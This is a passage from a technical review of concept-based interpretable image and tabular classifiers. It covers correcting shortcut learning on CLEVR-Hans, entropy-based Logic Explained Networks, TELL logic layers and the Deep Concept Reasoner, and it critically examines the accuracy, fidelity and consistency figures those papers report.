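A larger version has seven classes, four of them with misleading regularities, and some of its rules involve counting or position. In both versions, the validation images, which developers use to check a model during training, have the same misleading regularities as the training images, so a model that relies on them can still get a high validation score.

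An attention map does not reveal the problem either, because the cube's colour covers the same pixels as its shape. A network that detects large grey things and one that detects large cubes would both highlight the cube. Stammer and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten digits, where each digit has its own colour during training. A convolutional network classified all the training images correctly but only 23% of test images with different colours. When it misclassified a 0 as a 9 because the 0 had the colour of the nines, the map correctly highlighted the 0. A user could not fix this by marking the map, since ruling out the coloured pixels would also rule out the shape.

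### Turning a statement into a penalty

With a table, the user can name the attribute. A statement such as "if an image belongs to class 1, then one object is a large cube" becomes a second table $A$ for each training image, with a 1 for every entry the rule mentions and a 0 for the rest. In the scene above, the full rule for class 1 puts a 1 at "cube" and "large" in the first row and at "cylinder" and "large" in the second. Training then minimises

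$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \frac{\lambda}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{d} (A_{id} - \hat{e}_{id})^2,$$

where $\hat{e}_{id}$ is the importance score of entry $d$ in image $i$. If "grey" has a score of 0.4, it adds 0.16 to the sum, and training pushes the score towards 0. The Concept Transformer's explanation loss has the same form but compares attention weights with annotations, whereas this one compares estimates of what affected the class.

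A user who knows only what is wrong can state a prohibition. For "grey should never matter", $A$ has a 1 at every "grey" entry, and the penalty becomes

$$\lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{d} \Big(A_{id}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial z_{id}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{ik}\Big)^2.$$

This penalizes the network whenever a small change in greyness would change the class probabilities $\hat{y}_{ik}$, so a single sentence from the user applies to all 9,000 training images of the smaller data set.

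### What the corrections achieved

For comparison, Stammer and colleagues trained a convolutional network and corrected it on the image, penalising it when its map differed from the outlines of the relevant objects. The table gives each model's accuracy with and without the misleading regularities.

| Model | Three classes, misleading images | Three classes, test images | Seven classes, misleading images | Seven classes, test images |
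|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.6% | 70.3% | 96.1% | 84.5% |
| Same, corrected on the image | 99.7% | 70.8% | 96.1% | 89.3% |
| Object table | 98.6% | 81.7% | 96.9% | 91.0% |
| Same, corrected by rules | 100.0% | 91.3% | 98.8% | 95.0% |

Image corrections barely helped on three classes. They moved the convolutional network's map to the right objects, but the network could still use the wrong property of those objects. On seven classes they helped considerably, so they can help even when the misleading property occupies the same pixels as the true one.

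The object table did not prevent the error, and before correction the model's accuracy still fell by 17 points on the three-class test images. Part of the model's lead over the convolutional network also came from extra information, because Stammer and colleagues had trained its slot attention on CLEVR with attribute labels.

The corrections in the last row were the complete, true class rules, so the penalty gave the network the answer. The gain shows that the network can learn a correct rule in this form. When Stammer and colleagues replaced the predicted tables with the true ones, the corrected models classified nearly all test images correctly, so most of their errors with the predicted tables came from misread attributes.

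The ban on grey is closer to what a user might say. It raised accuracy on class 1 from 53.0% to 83.5%, but overall accuracy only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Because the three classes are equally large, average accuracy on the other two must have dropped from about 96% to 83%. The results also varied a lot between training runs. Stammer and colleagues describe the overall effect as a minor advantage, but losses on the other two classes seem to have largely offset the gain on class 1.

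In these experiments a program, not a person, supplied the corrections. A real user would have to notice "grey" in the explanations and know that it is not part of the class definition. That is easy for cubes but much harder where experts are still working out what defines a class, as with some diseases. The user can also reject only attributes that have a column in the table. CLEVR includes the labels for those columns, but somebody would have to write them for photographs. Objects are also harder to separate in photographs, and Locatello and colleagues expected slot attention trained by image reconstruction to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures.

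In *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (2025), a neuro-symbolic concept learner again did worse on the CLEVR-Hans test images than on the misleading validation images. Another way to avoid the error is to restrict the rules in advance. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction by Bridging Inductive Logic Programming and Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the high accuracy of an earlier system, NEUMANN, to slot attention and carefully designed background knowledge. The expert must supply that knowledge before training, without having seen any mistakes.

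### Slots for concepts instead of objects

The Concept-Centric Transformer, the successor to the Concept Transformer, assigns a concept to each slot. Its slots compete for image patches in the same way. The patches then attend to the finished slots through cross-attention, which produces class scores as in the Concept Transformer. Slots have no natural order, so the model adds a learned position code to each one to keep track of the concepts. A further penalty discourages attention spread over many concepts.

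On CIFAR-100, the concepts are the 100 detailed classes, and the model has to predict the super-class. *Concept-Centric Transformers* reports that the concept with the most attention was correct for 83.4% of images, compared with 73.3% for the Concept Transformer. Super-class accuracy differed much less, at 93.0% against 92.1%. For example, the Concept Transformer gave the most attention to "baby" in a picture of a boy but still predicted the correct super-class, "people".

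The Concept Transformer scores each concept for each class with fixed values $\beta_{ci}$. *Concept-Centric Transformers* makes these values depend on the content of the slots, which the model computes separately for each image, so two photographs with identical concept weights can end up in different classes. The paper claims the same guarantee of faithfulness as the Concept Transformer, and the proof holds for one image with its slots fixed, but a user can no longer learn how each concept affects each class across all images.

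The model classifies almost as well without concept labels. Its best version classified CUB species with 91.2% accuracy with labels and 90.9% without, while the Concept Transformer's accuracy dropped from 86.4% to 75.4%. Without labels, the concepts have no names, so the researchers described them afterwards from highlighted regions. One supposed concept covered the beak, the eyes and the tail.

### Finding the attributes without labels

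*Neural Concept Binder* (2024), from the same Darmstadt group as CLEVR-Hans, keeps one slot per object and is designed to discover the attributes from unlabelled images. It divides each slot into blocks and trains the network to reconstruct the images, in a way that encourages each block to hold one kind of property, such as colour. A clustering algorithm then groups similar block contents and gives each group a code, such as "C4". The model describes a new object by the code of the nearest group in each block.

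A person has to work out what the codes mean by looking at example objects, or by swapping one code and viewing the redrawn image. They can then merge two groups that both mean "purple", or delete a confused one. For a class defined as "large grey cube", the classifier's explanation listed five codes. On inspection, three meant grey, one meant large, and one covered both red and grey things. The person summarized the explanation as "a large gray object", so the classifier seemed to ignore shape.

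Discovered concepts are as vulnerable to misleading regularities as labelled ones. On a simplified version of the three-class data, with grey cubes in the training images, accuracy was 99.2% on misleading images and 79.3% on test images. Setting all the "grey" codes to zero and retraining the classifier worked better than adding a penalty, although the comparison used only one model. Zeroing removes the information, whereas a penalty only discourages its use. But zeroing depends on finding every code for grey, and the example above had four codes that were at least partly grey.

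Poor corrections can make a system perform worse. *Neural Concept Binder* includes sudoku puzzles in which pictures of objects replace the digits. A single misread object can make a puzzle unsolvable. In the harder version, with ten example pictures per digit, the system solved 38% of puzzles. Simulated human revisions of the concepts raised this to 49%, but revisions by GPT-4, a language model that can read images, lowered it to 28% because it merged or deleted too many useful concepts. All three figures varied by 20 points or more between training runs.

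A model can also learn from the answers to a task instead of attribute labels. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) trained a model on sums over the objects in CLEVR scenes and reports that the model identified the concepts with 96% accuracy. Such training risks reasoning shortcuts, in which a model reaches the right answers using the wrong concepts.

### Photographs

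All the corrections described so far concern computer-generated scenes. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) moves to photographs by replacing slots with a ready-made object detector. The detector proposes boxes, a filter removes those that are uncertain, overlapping or unsuitably sized, and a pretrained model scores the concepts in each remaining box and in the whole picture. A linear classifier combines the scores. The paper also introduces COCOLogic, a collection of everyday photographs in ten classes, such as "Pair of Pets", which are defined by logical rules about the objects in each photograph. It reports better results than ordinary concept bottleneck models.

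Most versions of this model add up or otherwise merge the scores of all the boxes before classification. This brings back the problem of the grey cube and the red cylinder, because the merged scores don't show which colour belonged to which object. One version keeps the boxes separate, but each additional box adds inputs to its classifier. The paper's experiments concern accuracy and design choices, so they do not show whether a user could correct such a model by stating a rule.

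Researchers have also applied slots to photographs. *DiCo* (2026) uses slots shared by images and text to find pictures of a person from a written description, and divides each slot into factors such as colour, texture and shape.

*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to train a classifier without corrections from a user. The concepts come from the Neural Concept Binder for CLEVR-Hans and from CLIP for photographs. For each image, one network selects a few concepts that help the classifier find the right class, and an opponent selects a few that might mislead it. The classifier receives only the selected concepts and may abstain. Turan and colleagues report that this training makes models rely less on shortcuts, though they did not design it for that purpose. Their theory concerns how well the selected concepts determine the class on the data at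 hand. If every large cube of class 1 is grey in those data, "grey" can meet that criterion, and rejecting it still takes someone who knows the true rule or images in which the cubes have other colours.

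## Rules over a few selected concepts: entropy-based networks

Unlike the importance scores in the CLEVR-Hans experiments, a logical formula can express NOT and distinguish AND from OR. Barbiero and colleagues presented a network at the 2022 AAAI conference that puts attention weights on named concepts, keeps only a few concepts for each class, and produces a formula over them. It belongs to a family called Logic Explained Networks.

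### From connection weights to a short list of concepts

The network's input is a list of concept values between 0 and 1. For photographs, a concept encoder produces these values. For tables such as hospital records, Barbiero and colleagues turned the columns into yes-or-no categories, such as "high age" and "normal age". Each class has its own first layer, which selects the concepts for that class.

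Every concept has a connection to every neuron in this layer. The method measures the relevance of concept $j$ for class $i$ by adding up the absolute values of its connection weights, a sum known as the L1 norm:

$$\gamma_j^i = \lVert W_j^i \rVert_1 .$$

A softmax with temperature $\tau$ makes the concepts compete for a total weight of 1. Dividing by the largest weight then rescales the result so that the top concept always gets exactly 1:

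$$\alpha_j^i = \frac{e^{\gamma_j^i/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{\gamma_l^i/\tau}}, \qquad \tilde{\alpha}_j^i = \frac{\alpha_j^i}{\max_u \alpha_u^i}.$$

The network multiplies each concept value by its rescaled weight before using it. Without the rescaling, the weights of a hundred concepts would sum to 1, and most inputs would shrink to nearly zero.

Here is a made-up first layer for the Painted Bunting, with two neurons, three concepts and a temperature of 1:

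| Concept | Connection weights | Relevance | After softmax | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue nape | 2, −1 | 3.0 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Grey bill | 1.5, 1.3 | 2.8 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| White belly | −0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Relevance ignores the signs of the connections, so it measures how strongly a concept affects the class but not whether the concept counts for or against it, which the rule specifies later.

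Only concepts with a rescaled weight of at least 0.5 can appear in the rule. Here the blue nape and the grey bill stay and the white belly drops out. The rescaled weight equals $e^{-(\gamma_{\max}-\gamma_j)/\tau}$, so a concept is kept if its relevance is within $\tau \ln 2$, or about $0.69\tau$, of the highest. The white belly would have needed a relevance of at least 2.31. At a temperature of 0.25 the grey bill would also drop out, with a weight of 0.45, and at a temperature of 5 all three concepts would stay. Barbiero and colleagues used temperatures of 0.7 for two of their data sets and 5 for the other two.

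In his doctoral thesis, *Deep concept reasoning* (2023), Barbiero called this selection a "sparse attention layer". Its attention weights stay fixed after training, unlike those in a transformer, so a user can inspect the selection for a class once instead of image by image. The drawback is that all members of a class share the same selection, even if they look quite different.

The weights also constrain the network more than the attention weights in the dispute over LSTMs did. A concept with a low weight would need very strong connections to matter, and those would raise its relevance and therefore its weight. In the example, the white belly can change the inputs to the two neurons by at most 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04 in total, while the blue nape can change them by 3.

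### Why the training penalises entropy

Nothing so far pushes the network to rely on few concepts. For that, Barbiero and colleagues add a penalty on the entropy of the softmax weights:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda \sum_i H(\alpha^i), \qquad H(\alpha^i) = -\sum_j \alpha_j^i \log \alpha_j^i .$$

Entropy is highest when all concepts have equal weight and 0 when one concept has all the weight. For three concepts the maximum is 1.10, and the weights in the table have an entropy of 0.84. Most of that comes from the near tie between the nape and the bill, so the penalty pushes the network to rely on only one of them unless both are necessary to classify the birds.

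A more common way to remove unneeded inputs is to penalise the absolute size of all the connection weights. Barbiero and colleagues compared the two penalties on a toy problem with four inputs, where one class was the exclusive-or of the first two and another was the OR of the last two. With the weight-size penalty, the third input kept a rescaled weight of about 0.99 for the first class, although it is irrelevant to that class. The entropy penalty removed such inputs, and the extracted rules were correct. This is probably because the rescaled weights depend only on differences between relevances, and shrinking all connections together reduces these differences and pulls every rescaled weight towards 1.

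The effect is harder to see on real data. On a data set about democracies, Barbiero and colleagues varied $\lambda$ by a factor of a thousand and the temperature between 4 and 6. The average rule length ranged from 1.6 to 3.3 terms, and rules did not clearly get shorter as the penalty grew.

### From photographs to a truth table

After training, the method runs a set of examples through the network and rounds the surviving concept values and the output at 0.5. Each example becomes one row of a truth table. With the two surviving concepts from above, four invented photographs might give:

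| Photograph | Blue nape | Grey bill | Network's output | Row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0, 1 → 0 |

Only the combination 1, 1 gives an output of 1, so the rule is that a bird is a Painted Bunting if and only if it has a blue nape and a grey bill.

Barbiero and colleagues call this an empirical truth table, since rows can repeat and some combinations may never occur. For example, each of the four photographs has at least one of the two concepts, so no row has neither. Large data sets can produce many clauses that fit only a few unusual examples. The method therefore ranks the clauses by the number of examples they cover and adds them one at a time as long as the rule gets more accurate on validation data.

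### Three related networks

*Logic Explained Networks* describes three other members of the family, which differ mainly in how they discard concepts.

The ψ (psi) network, the oldest of these networks, is the sparsely connected one whose rule for intensive-care patients agreed with its predictions only about half the time. Each neuron keeps between two and nine incoming connections and has its own small formula. Merging these formulas gives the final rule. For exclusive-or, two hidden neurons can each represent one AND-clause, and the output neuron joins them with OR.

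The µ (mu) network discards concepts only at the input. Halfway through training, it measures the strength of each concept's outgoing connections, divides by the largest, and cuts off every concept below 0.5. The rest of the network remains unrestricted. This is close to the entropy-based method, except that a discarded concept can no longer affect the prediction.

The third network uses ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output 0 otherwise. For a given input, the active neurons form a linear network, which simplifies to one weighted sum of the concepts. The weights in that sum show which concepts matter for this input, and the method builds the rule for a class from many such local explanations. On CUB, the ReLU network was slightly more accurate than the ψ and µ networks, but its rules averaged 61 terms.

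### Accuracy on four data sets

Barbiero and colleagues tested the entropy-based network on CUB, on even and odd MNIST digits, and on two tabular datasets, MIMIC-II and V-Dem. MIMIC-II contains the records of 32,536 intensive-care patients, and the network predicted from 90 yes-or-no features whether a patient recovers. V-Dem describes the political systems of 202 countries from 1789 to 2020. One network predicted 82 indices, such as freedom of expression, from 483 detailed indicators, such as media bias. A second network then used the indices to decide whether a country was an electoral democracy, and the rules come from this second step.

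The comparison included decision trees, the ψ network and Bayesian rule lists. Bayesian rule lists collect frequent combinations of features and use statistics to choose a short list of IF-THEN rules from them. An ordinary neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, served as baselines that people cannot readily interpret.

| Data set | Entropy-based network | Decision tree | Bayesian rule list | ψ network | Ordinary network | Random forest |
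|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 79.1% | 77.5% | 76.4% | 77.2% | 77.8% | 78.9% |
| V-Dem | 94.5% | 85.6% | 91.2% | 89.8% | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| MNIST | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| CUB | 93.0% | 81.6% | 90.8% | 91.9% | 93.1% | 91.9% |

The entropy-based network was as accurate as the ordinary one on every dataset, so choosing few concepts reduced accuracy little, if at all. Its lead over the readable methods is less certain. Barbiero and colleagues tuned the settings of their own network but ran the Bayesian rule lists with default settings, because tuning them would have taken too long. They also limited the depth of the decision trees to keep the rules similar in length, and a deeper tree might have done better on V-Dem and CUB.

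The CUB figures in the table can be compared only with one another, not with those from other papers. The 93.0% is well above results on the same photographs from the Concept Transformer (88.0%), Ramachandram's part-based model (88.9%) and the ordinary network of Koh and colleagues (82.5%). But in this experiment even a small ten-layer network, trained from scratch on the pixels, reached 93.1%, so the lead cannot come from the concepts or the rules. The data split is probably part of the reason. Barbiero and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which leaves up to four fifths of the photographs, about 9,400, for training, while Ramachandram trained on 5,394. Barbiero and colleagues also define accuracy only as how well a model "identifies the target classes on unseen data", without stating whether that means picking the one correct species out of 200.

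### Short rules, and what they leave out

The clearest advantage of the entropy-based network is that its rules are short. The table gives the average number of terms, followed by the explanation accuracy.

| Data set | Entropy-based network | Decision tree | Bayesian rule list | ψ network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 3.5 terms, 66.9% | 66.6 terms, 69.2% | 57.7 terms, 70.6% | 20.6 terms, 49.5% |
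| V-Dem | 3.1 terms, 89.9% | 30.2 terms, 85.5% | 145.7 terms, 91.2% | 5.4 terms, 67.1% |
| MNIST | 50.0 terms, 99.6% | 47.5 terms, 99.7% | 1,352.3 terms, 99.8% | 96.9 terms, 65.6% |
| CUB | 3.7 terms, 95.2% | 45.9 terms, 89.4% | 8.9 terms, 96.0% | 16.0 terms, 76.1% |

Bayesian rule lists produced slightly more accurate rules than the entropy-based network on all four data sets, but the rules were longer, and on CUB they took about three days to compute, compared with three minutes for the network.

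Some of the CUB rules are very short. A bird is a Rhinoceros Auklet if and only if it is medium-sized and has buff legs. The Black-footed Albatross needs six terms, four of them negations such as "NOT white belly", and the Least Flycatcher needs ten. These rules are all single AND-clauses, probably because the majority vote on the labels leaves only one description per species. With labels for each bird, a species whose males and females differ would probably need at least two clauses.

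Another problem is that the MIMIC-II rules do not assign every patient exactly one outcome. In the rules Barbiero and colleagues report, a patient recovers if and only if the patient has no liver disease, stroke or cancer. A patient fails to recover if and only if the patient has cancer, or is old and did not receive a normal amount of intravenous fluid on the first day. A younger patient with liver disease but no cancer fits neither rule, while an old patient with none of the three diseases but an abnormal amount of fluid fits both. This can happen because each class has its own first layer, selection of concepts and truth table. The network can still classify every patient by picking the class with the higher score, but the rules have no scores to compare.

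The V-Dem rules overlap in the same way. One rule classifies a country as an electoral democracy if it has free and fair elections, elected officials and an active civil society. The other classifies it as not an electoral democracy if it lacks any of these three, or if access to power or the distribution of resources is unequal. A country that has all three but is unequal in either respect therefore satisfies both rules.

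### Rules that change from run to run

Over five training runs on different parts of the data, the entropy-based network scored 100% for consistency on MNIST, where every digit belongs in the rule, but only 46% on V-Dem, 36% on CUB and 29% on MIMIC-II. Decision trees scored 72% on V-Dem and 40% on MIMIC-II. Barbiero and colleagues call the Bayesian rule lists the most consistent method, "closely followed" by the entropy-based network. Averaged over all four data sets, the network comes second with 53%, compared with 62% for the rule lists, but without MNIST its average falls to 37%, below the trees' 45%.

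Correlated concepts are a likely cause, because when two concepts usually occur together, the entropy penalty rewards the network for choosing one. Small differences in the training data can then decide which concept ends up within $0.69\tau$ of the top. This matters most when someone wants to learn about the world from the rules, as Barbiero and colleagues hope scientists will. For example, the µ network predicted death in MIMIC-II patients from stroke, old age and the absence of atrial fibrillation. Of these three, only old age appears in the entropy-based network's rule for patients who do not recover, although the two networks are about equally accurate, so neither rule is good evidence about what patients die of.

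The µ network's rules are longer but mostly more stable:

| Data set | Terms, entropy-based | Terms, µ network | Fidelity, entropy-based | Fidelity, µ network | Consistency, entropy-based | Consistency, µ network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 3.5 | 15.8 | 79.1% | 88.4% | 28.8% | 71.4% |
| V-Dem | 3.1 | 9.1 | 90.9% | 94.7% | 46.3% | 41.7% |
| MNIST | 50.0 | 80.5 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
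| CUB | 3.7 | 14.7 | 99.9% | 95.2% | 35.5% | 76.9% |

The µ network's higher consistency may come partly from its longer rules, because a rule with fifteen terms has more room for the same concepts to recur. Perfect consistency on MNIST doesn't show that the concepts are right, since a network that mixes up "two" and "four" can still tell even digits from odd ones.

### Where the rule and the network disagree

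On V-Dem, MNIST and CUB, the entropy-based network and its rules gave the same answer for more than 90% of test examples. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the method comes very close to a white box, a model that classifies using the rule itself. But on MIMIC-II, the rule and the network gave different answers for one in five patients. Barbiero and colleagues call these figures "out-of-distribution" fidelity, but the test examples came from ordinary cross-validation, so they resemble the training data. Agreement could be lower on unusual patients or photographs.

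Several steps of the extraction can lead to disagreements between the rule and the network, including the rounding of concept values. If a fifth photograph had 0.55 for both the blue nape and the grey bill, the network might output only 0.3, while the rule would identify a Painted Bunting.

Selecting concepts also causes errors. A concept with a rescaled weight of 0.4 is left out of the rule, but the network still uses it at 40% strength. Ten such concepts can together outweigh the two or three in the rule. The µ network avoids this by removing such concepts during training, which may help explain its higher fidelity on MIMIC-II. Its fidelity is lower on CUB, though, so other sources of error must matter too. One candidate is the last step, which leaves out clauses that don't improve the rule's accuracy on validation data. This step measures accuracy against the true classes, not the network's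 answers, so it can leave out a clause that reproduces one of the network's mistakes.

The truth table only has rows for combinations of concepts that occurred. The µ network's rule for even digits is "NOT one AND NOT three AND NOT five AND NOT seven AND NOT nine". It agrees with the entropy-based network's 50-term rule whenever the concept encoder recognises exactly one digit. If the encoder recognises no digit, for example because the image shows a letter, the µ rule gives "even" and the longer rule does not. Neither rule was extracted from examples of that kind, so you would have to run each network to see how it classifies them.

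### Reading the rule off the weights

*Transparent Explainable Logic Layers* (Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues, 2024) introduces TELL, a layer whose weights are already a rule, so no rule needs to be extracted. Ragno's article for a general audience, *TELL* (AIhub, 2025), presents the layer as a way to fix the mismatch between Logic Explained Networks and the rules extracted from them.

A neuron in the new layer computes

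$$y = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and exceeds 0.5 exactly when its input is positive. Ragno and colleagues allow only positive weights $w$, while the bias $b$ can have any sign. If the inputs are 0 or 1, each one simply switches its weight on or off. The neuron answers yes whenever the weights that are switched on add up to more than $-b$.

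The article uses weights of 5, 2 and 2 with a bias of −2.5. Suppose they belong to red breast, blue nape and grey bill. The search for the rule starts with the largest weight:

1. Red breast alone contributes 5, which is more than 2.5, so "red breast" is a complete clause. Adding other concepts to it is pointless, because positive weights can only increase the sum.
2. Blue nape alone contributes 2, which is too little.
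3. Blue nape and grey bill together contribute 4, so "blue nape AND grey bill" is a second clause.
4. Grey bill alone contributes 2, again too little.

The rule is "red breast OR (blue nape AND grey bill)". It holds for all eight combinations of the three concepts, including any that never occurred in the data. The method finds it without a truth table or a validation set. Sorting the weights and skipping everything that contains a finished clause saves a lot of searching.

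This exactness has drawbacks. A neuron with only positive weights can't express NOT, because adding a concept never lowers its output. Supplying "no white belly" as an extra input solves this, but exclusive-or still needs a second layer. An exact rule can also be too long to read. If twenty concepts each have a weight of 1 and the bias is −9.5, the neuron outputs yes when any ten of them are present, and writing this as an OR of AND-clauses takes 184,756 clauses. The entropy-based network would give a shorter but less faithful rule here.

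The match is also exact only if every input is 0 or 1. With a blue nape of 0.6, a grey bill of 0.6 and no red breast, the weights above give 2.4 − 2.5 = −0.1, so the neuron's output is no. But the rule is true, because both concepts round to 1. To handle such values, Ragno and colleagues designed TELL, which sets thresholds automatically and builds its rules from statements of the form "this value is above its threshold". They report that TELL classifies about as well as earlier methods and that its rules agree with its outputs more often.

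### Beyond explaining a classifier of one's own

*Logic Explained Networks* also tests the rules in other roles, including defending a CUB classifier against adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to cause a wrong answer. The classifier predicted both the species and its attributes. If these predictions contradicted the rules, for example a Black-footed Albatross with a white breast, the system could reject the image. Accuracy under attack rose considerably, and the long rules of the ReLU network gave the best protection. However, the attack targeted only the species prediction, and an attacker who knows the rules could try to change the predicted attributes to match.

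In another experiment, the networks sorted handwritten digits into two groups without group labels. The ψ network separated even from odd digits with 99.9% accuracy and described each group in two terms, such as "odd AND NOT even". "Odd" and "even" were among its twelve input concepts, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Even so, the µ network found the same short description less reliably, with a consistency of 35%.

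The networks can also explain another classifier, but the results on MIMIC-II are hard to interpret. The µ network matched the other model's answers for 79.4% of patients, while its rules reportedly matched them for 88.4%. It would be odd for rules extracted from a copy to match the original so much better than the copy does. The 88.4% figure is also identical to the µ network's fidelity when it explains itself, so it may not measure agreement with the other model.

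More recent work applies the idea to graph neural networks, which classify structures made of nodes and links, such as molecules, by passing information between neighbouring nodes. Most explanations for these networks highlight important nodes or features. In *Faithful Explanations for Graph Classification Using Logic*, Ragno, Plantevit and Robardet (2025) instead use TELL to approximate how a trained network gets from its node vectors to a decision. They report that the explanations are faithful, short and stable, and that they outperform existing methods on artificial and real graphs. The rules are exact for the added TELL layer, but that layer only approximates the original network, so how well the rules describe the network still has to be measured.

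A graph also has no ready-made concepts like "grey bill". The numbers in a node's vector have no names, so a rule about them would mean little to a chemist. In a seminar on this work, *On Logic-Based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, Ragno (2025) described rules whose terms are the presence of particular subgraphs, small patterns of connected nodes that a person can at least look at. He also presented a model, accepted at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, that derives rules for its own decisions and so has no separate network to approximate.

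## Rules written or chosen for each input

After training, the entropy-based network yields one formula per class, which has to cover every input. Two later systems use a separate rule for each input and evaluate it to make the prediction, so nobody has to extract the rule afterwards. The Deep Concept Reasoner generates a new rule for each input, while the Concept-based Memory Reasoner selects one from a fixed list that people can read before they use the model.

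### Concepts as vectors

One number per concept may not contain enough information for the task. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an artificial data set in which each example contains two arrows. Each arrow has one concept, which is true if the arrow points roughly the same way as a fixed reference arrow. The class depends on whether the two arrows point roughly the same way. The concepts only narrow each arrow down to half of all directions, which isn't enough to determine the class.

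The Concept Embedding Model, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives each concept a vector in addition to its truth value. This vector, the concept's embedding, can hold details such as the exact direction of an arrow, and models that classify from embeddings are more accurate. But the vector's entries have no names. If the embedding of "yellow" is [2.3, 0.3, −3.5, …], nobody can say what −3.5 stands for, so a decision tree that splits on that entry produces a rule nobody can understand. An embedding can also carry any other information about the image, including the answer.

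The Deep Concept Reasoner is designed to keep the accuracy of embeddings while recovering the meaning of the concepts. It uses the embeddings only to construct a rule, then evaluates that rule on the concepts' truth values. "Yellow" in the rule therefore refers to a single number, trained to match the human labels for yellow.

### Constructing and evaluating a rule

For each class $j$, the model has two small networks that process the embedding $\mathbf{c}_i$ of every concept. One outputs the concept's role $\phi_j(\mathbf{c}_i)$, which is near 1 if the concept should appear plain in the rule and near 0 if it should appear with NOT. The other outputs its relevance $\psi_j(\mathbf{c}_i)$, which is near 0 if the rule should leave the concept out. With $\hat{c}_i$ for the truth value, the prediction is

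$$\hat{y}_j = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} \Big( \neg\psi_j(\mathbf{c}_i) \;\lor\; \big(\phi_j(\mathbf{c}_i) \Leftrightarrow \hat{c}_i\big) \Big).$$

The large symbol joins all $k$ terms with AND. The double arrow is true when both sides agree, so a role of 1 keeps the concept's truth value and a role of 0 reverses it. If a concept is irrelevant, its term is true, so it has no effect on the AND.

To make the concepts compete, the relevance network first gives each one a score $s_i$. Barbiero and colleagues put the scores through a log-softmax, subtract the average and apply a sigmoid. The softmax's normalising term cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

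$$\psi_j(\mathbf{c}_i) = \sigma(s_i - \bar{s}),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score. A concept is relevant if it scores above average, and when all scores are equal, every relevance is 0.5. This is attention only in a loose sense. The relevances don't have to sum to 1, and the model doesn't use them to take a weighted average. They switch the terms of a formula on and off.

A made-up example combines three concepts from the photograph of the Painted Bunting with the minimum-and-maximum version of fuzzy logic, which Barbiero and colleagues used. In this version, the double arrow becomes $\min\{\max(1-\phi,\hat{c}),\, \max(1-\hat{c},\phi)\}$.

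| Concept | Truth value | Role | Score | Relevance | Value after role | Final term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue nape | 0.95 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| White belly | 0.05 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Grey legs | 0.80 | 0.7 | −2 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The rule for this photograph is "blue nape AND NOT white belly", and the output is the smallest of the final terms, 0.80. If the roles and relevances were exactly 0 or 1, the same rule would give 0.95. The difference comes from the role of the white belly, which is 0.2 instead of 0. The output therefore depends on numbers computed from the embeddings as well as on the rule and the truth values. This may matter little in practice, since rounding the rules changed the predicted class in at most 0.02% of cases on three tasks with simple logic.

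### Accuracy and recovered rules

Barbiero and colleagues compared their model with decision trees and other readable classifiers that use only truth values. On the hardest tasks, including the arrows, its ROC AUC, a measure of how reliably a model ranks members of a class above non-members, was up to about 25% higher. Decision trees and logistic regression also improved on most tasks when they received embeddings, so the extra accuracy comes from the embeddings rather than the logic.

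Another large gain came on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The models were trained on the three most common attributes but tested on the third, fourth and fifth most common. The Deep Concept Reasoner still worked, because its networks can process the embedding of any concept. Models using truth values performed close to chance, and could hardly have done better, because they had no trained connections for two of the three test attributes.

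The best evidence that the rules can be right comes from an addition task. The model saw pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sum and had to learn both the digits and the rules. It reached 97.4% accuracy, compared with 97.2% to 98.0% for four systems that were given the rules of addition in advance. Across 10,000 training examples, Barbiero and colleagues list the correct rule for all 100 pairs of digits, plus one wrong rule, 3 + 6 = 8, which occurred once. Because the digits had no labels, a person had to work out which concept stood for which digit. The model also needed two constraints. One forced it to choose a single digit per image, and the other was an additional classifier that had to predict the sum from the concepts' truth values alone. Without them, the model could have stored the digits' identities in the embeddings and left the truth values meaningless.

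The results on other tasks with known logic are weaker. The model recovered the four clauses of exclusive-or, but both concepts belong in every clause, so the task doesn't test whether the model can leave out an irrelevant concept. Another task has three hidden numbers, and each concept indicates whether one of them is positive. The class depends only on the sum of the first two numbers, yet all three concepts appear in both the reported rules and the "ground-truth" rules that Barbiero and colleagues compare them with.

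This results from the training settings. Before applying the sigmoid, the model subtracts the average log-softmax value multiplied by a temperature parameter, which Barbiero and colleagues set to 100 for these tasks. Log-softmax values are never positive, so subtracting 100 times their average adds a large positive number. With only two or three concepts, every concept then gets a relevance of almost exactly 1. The reported rule lengths on the artificial tasks are consistent with this, since they always equal the number of concepts.

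Barbiero and colleagues also use the rules to explain mistakes. In the task with three hidden numbers, they attribute four misclassifications to wrongly predicted concepts. However, in all four cases the first number is negative and the second positive according to the concepts. The sign of the sum then depends on which number has the larger absolute value, so even perfect concept values would not have determined the class.

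### Counterfactual tests

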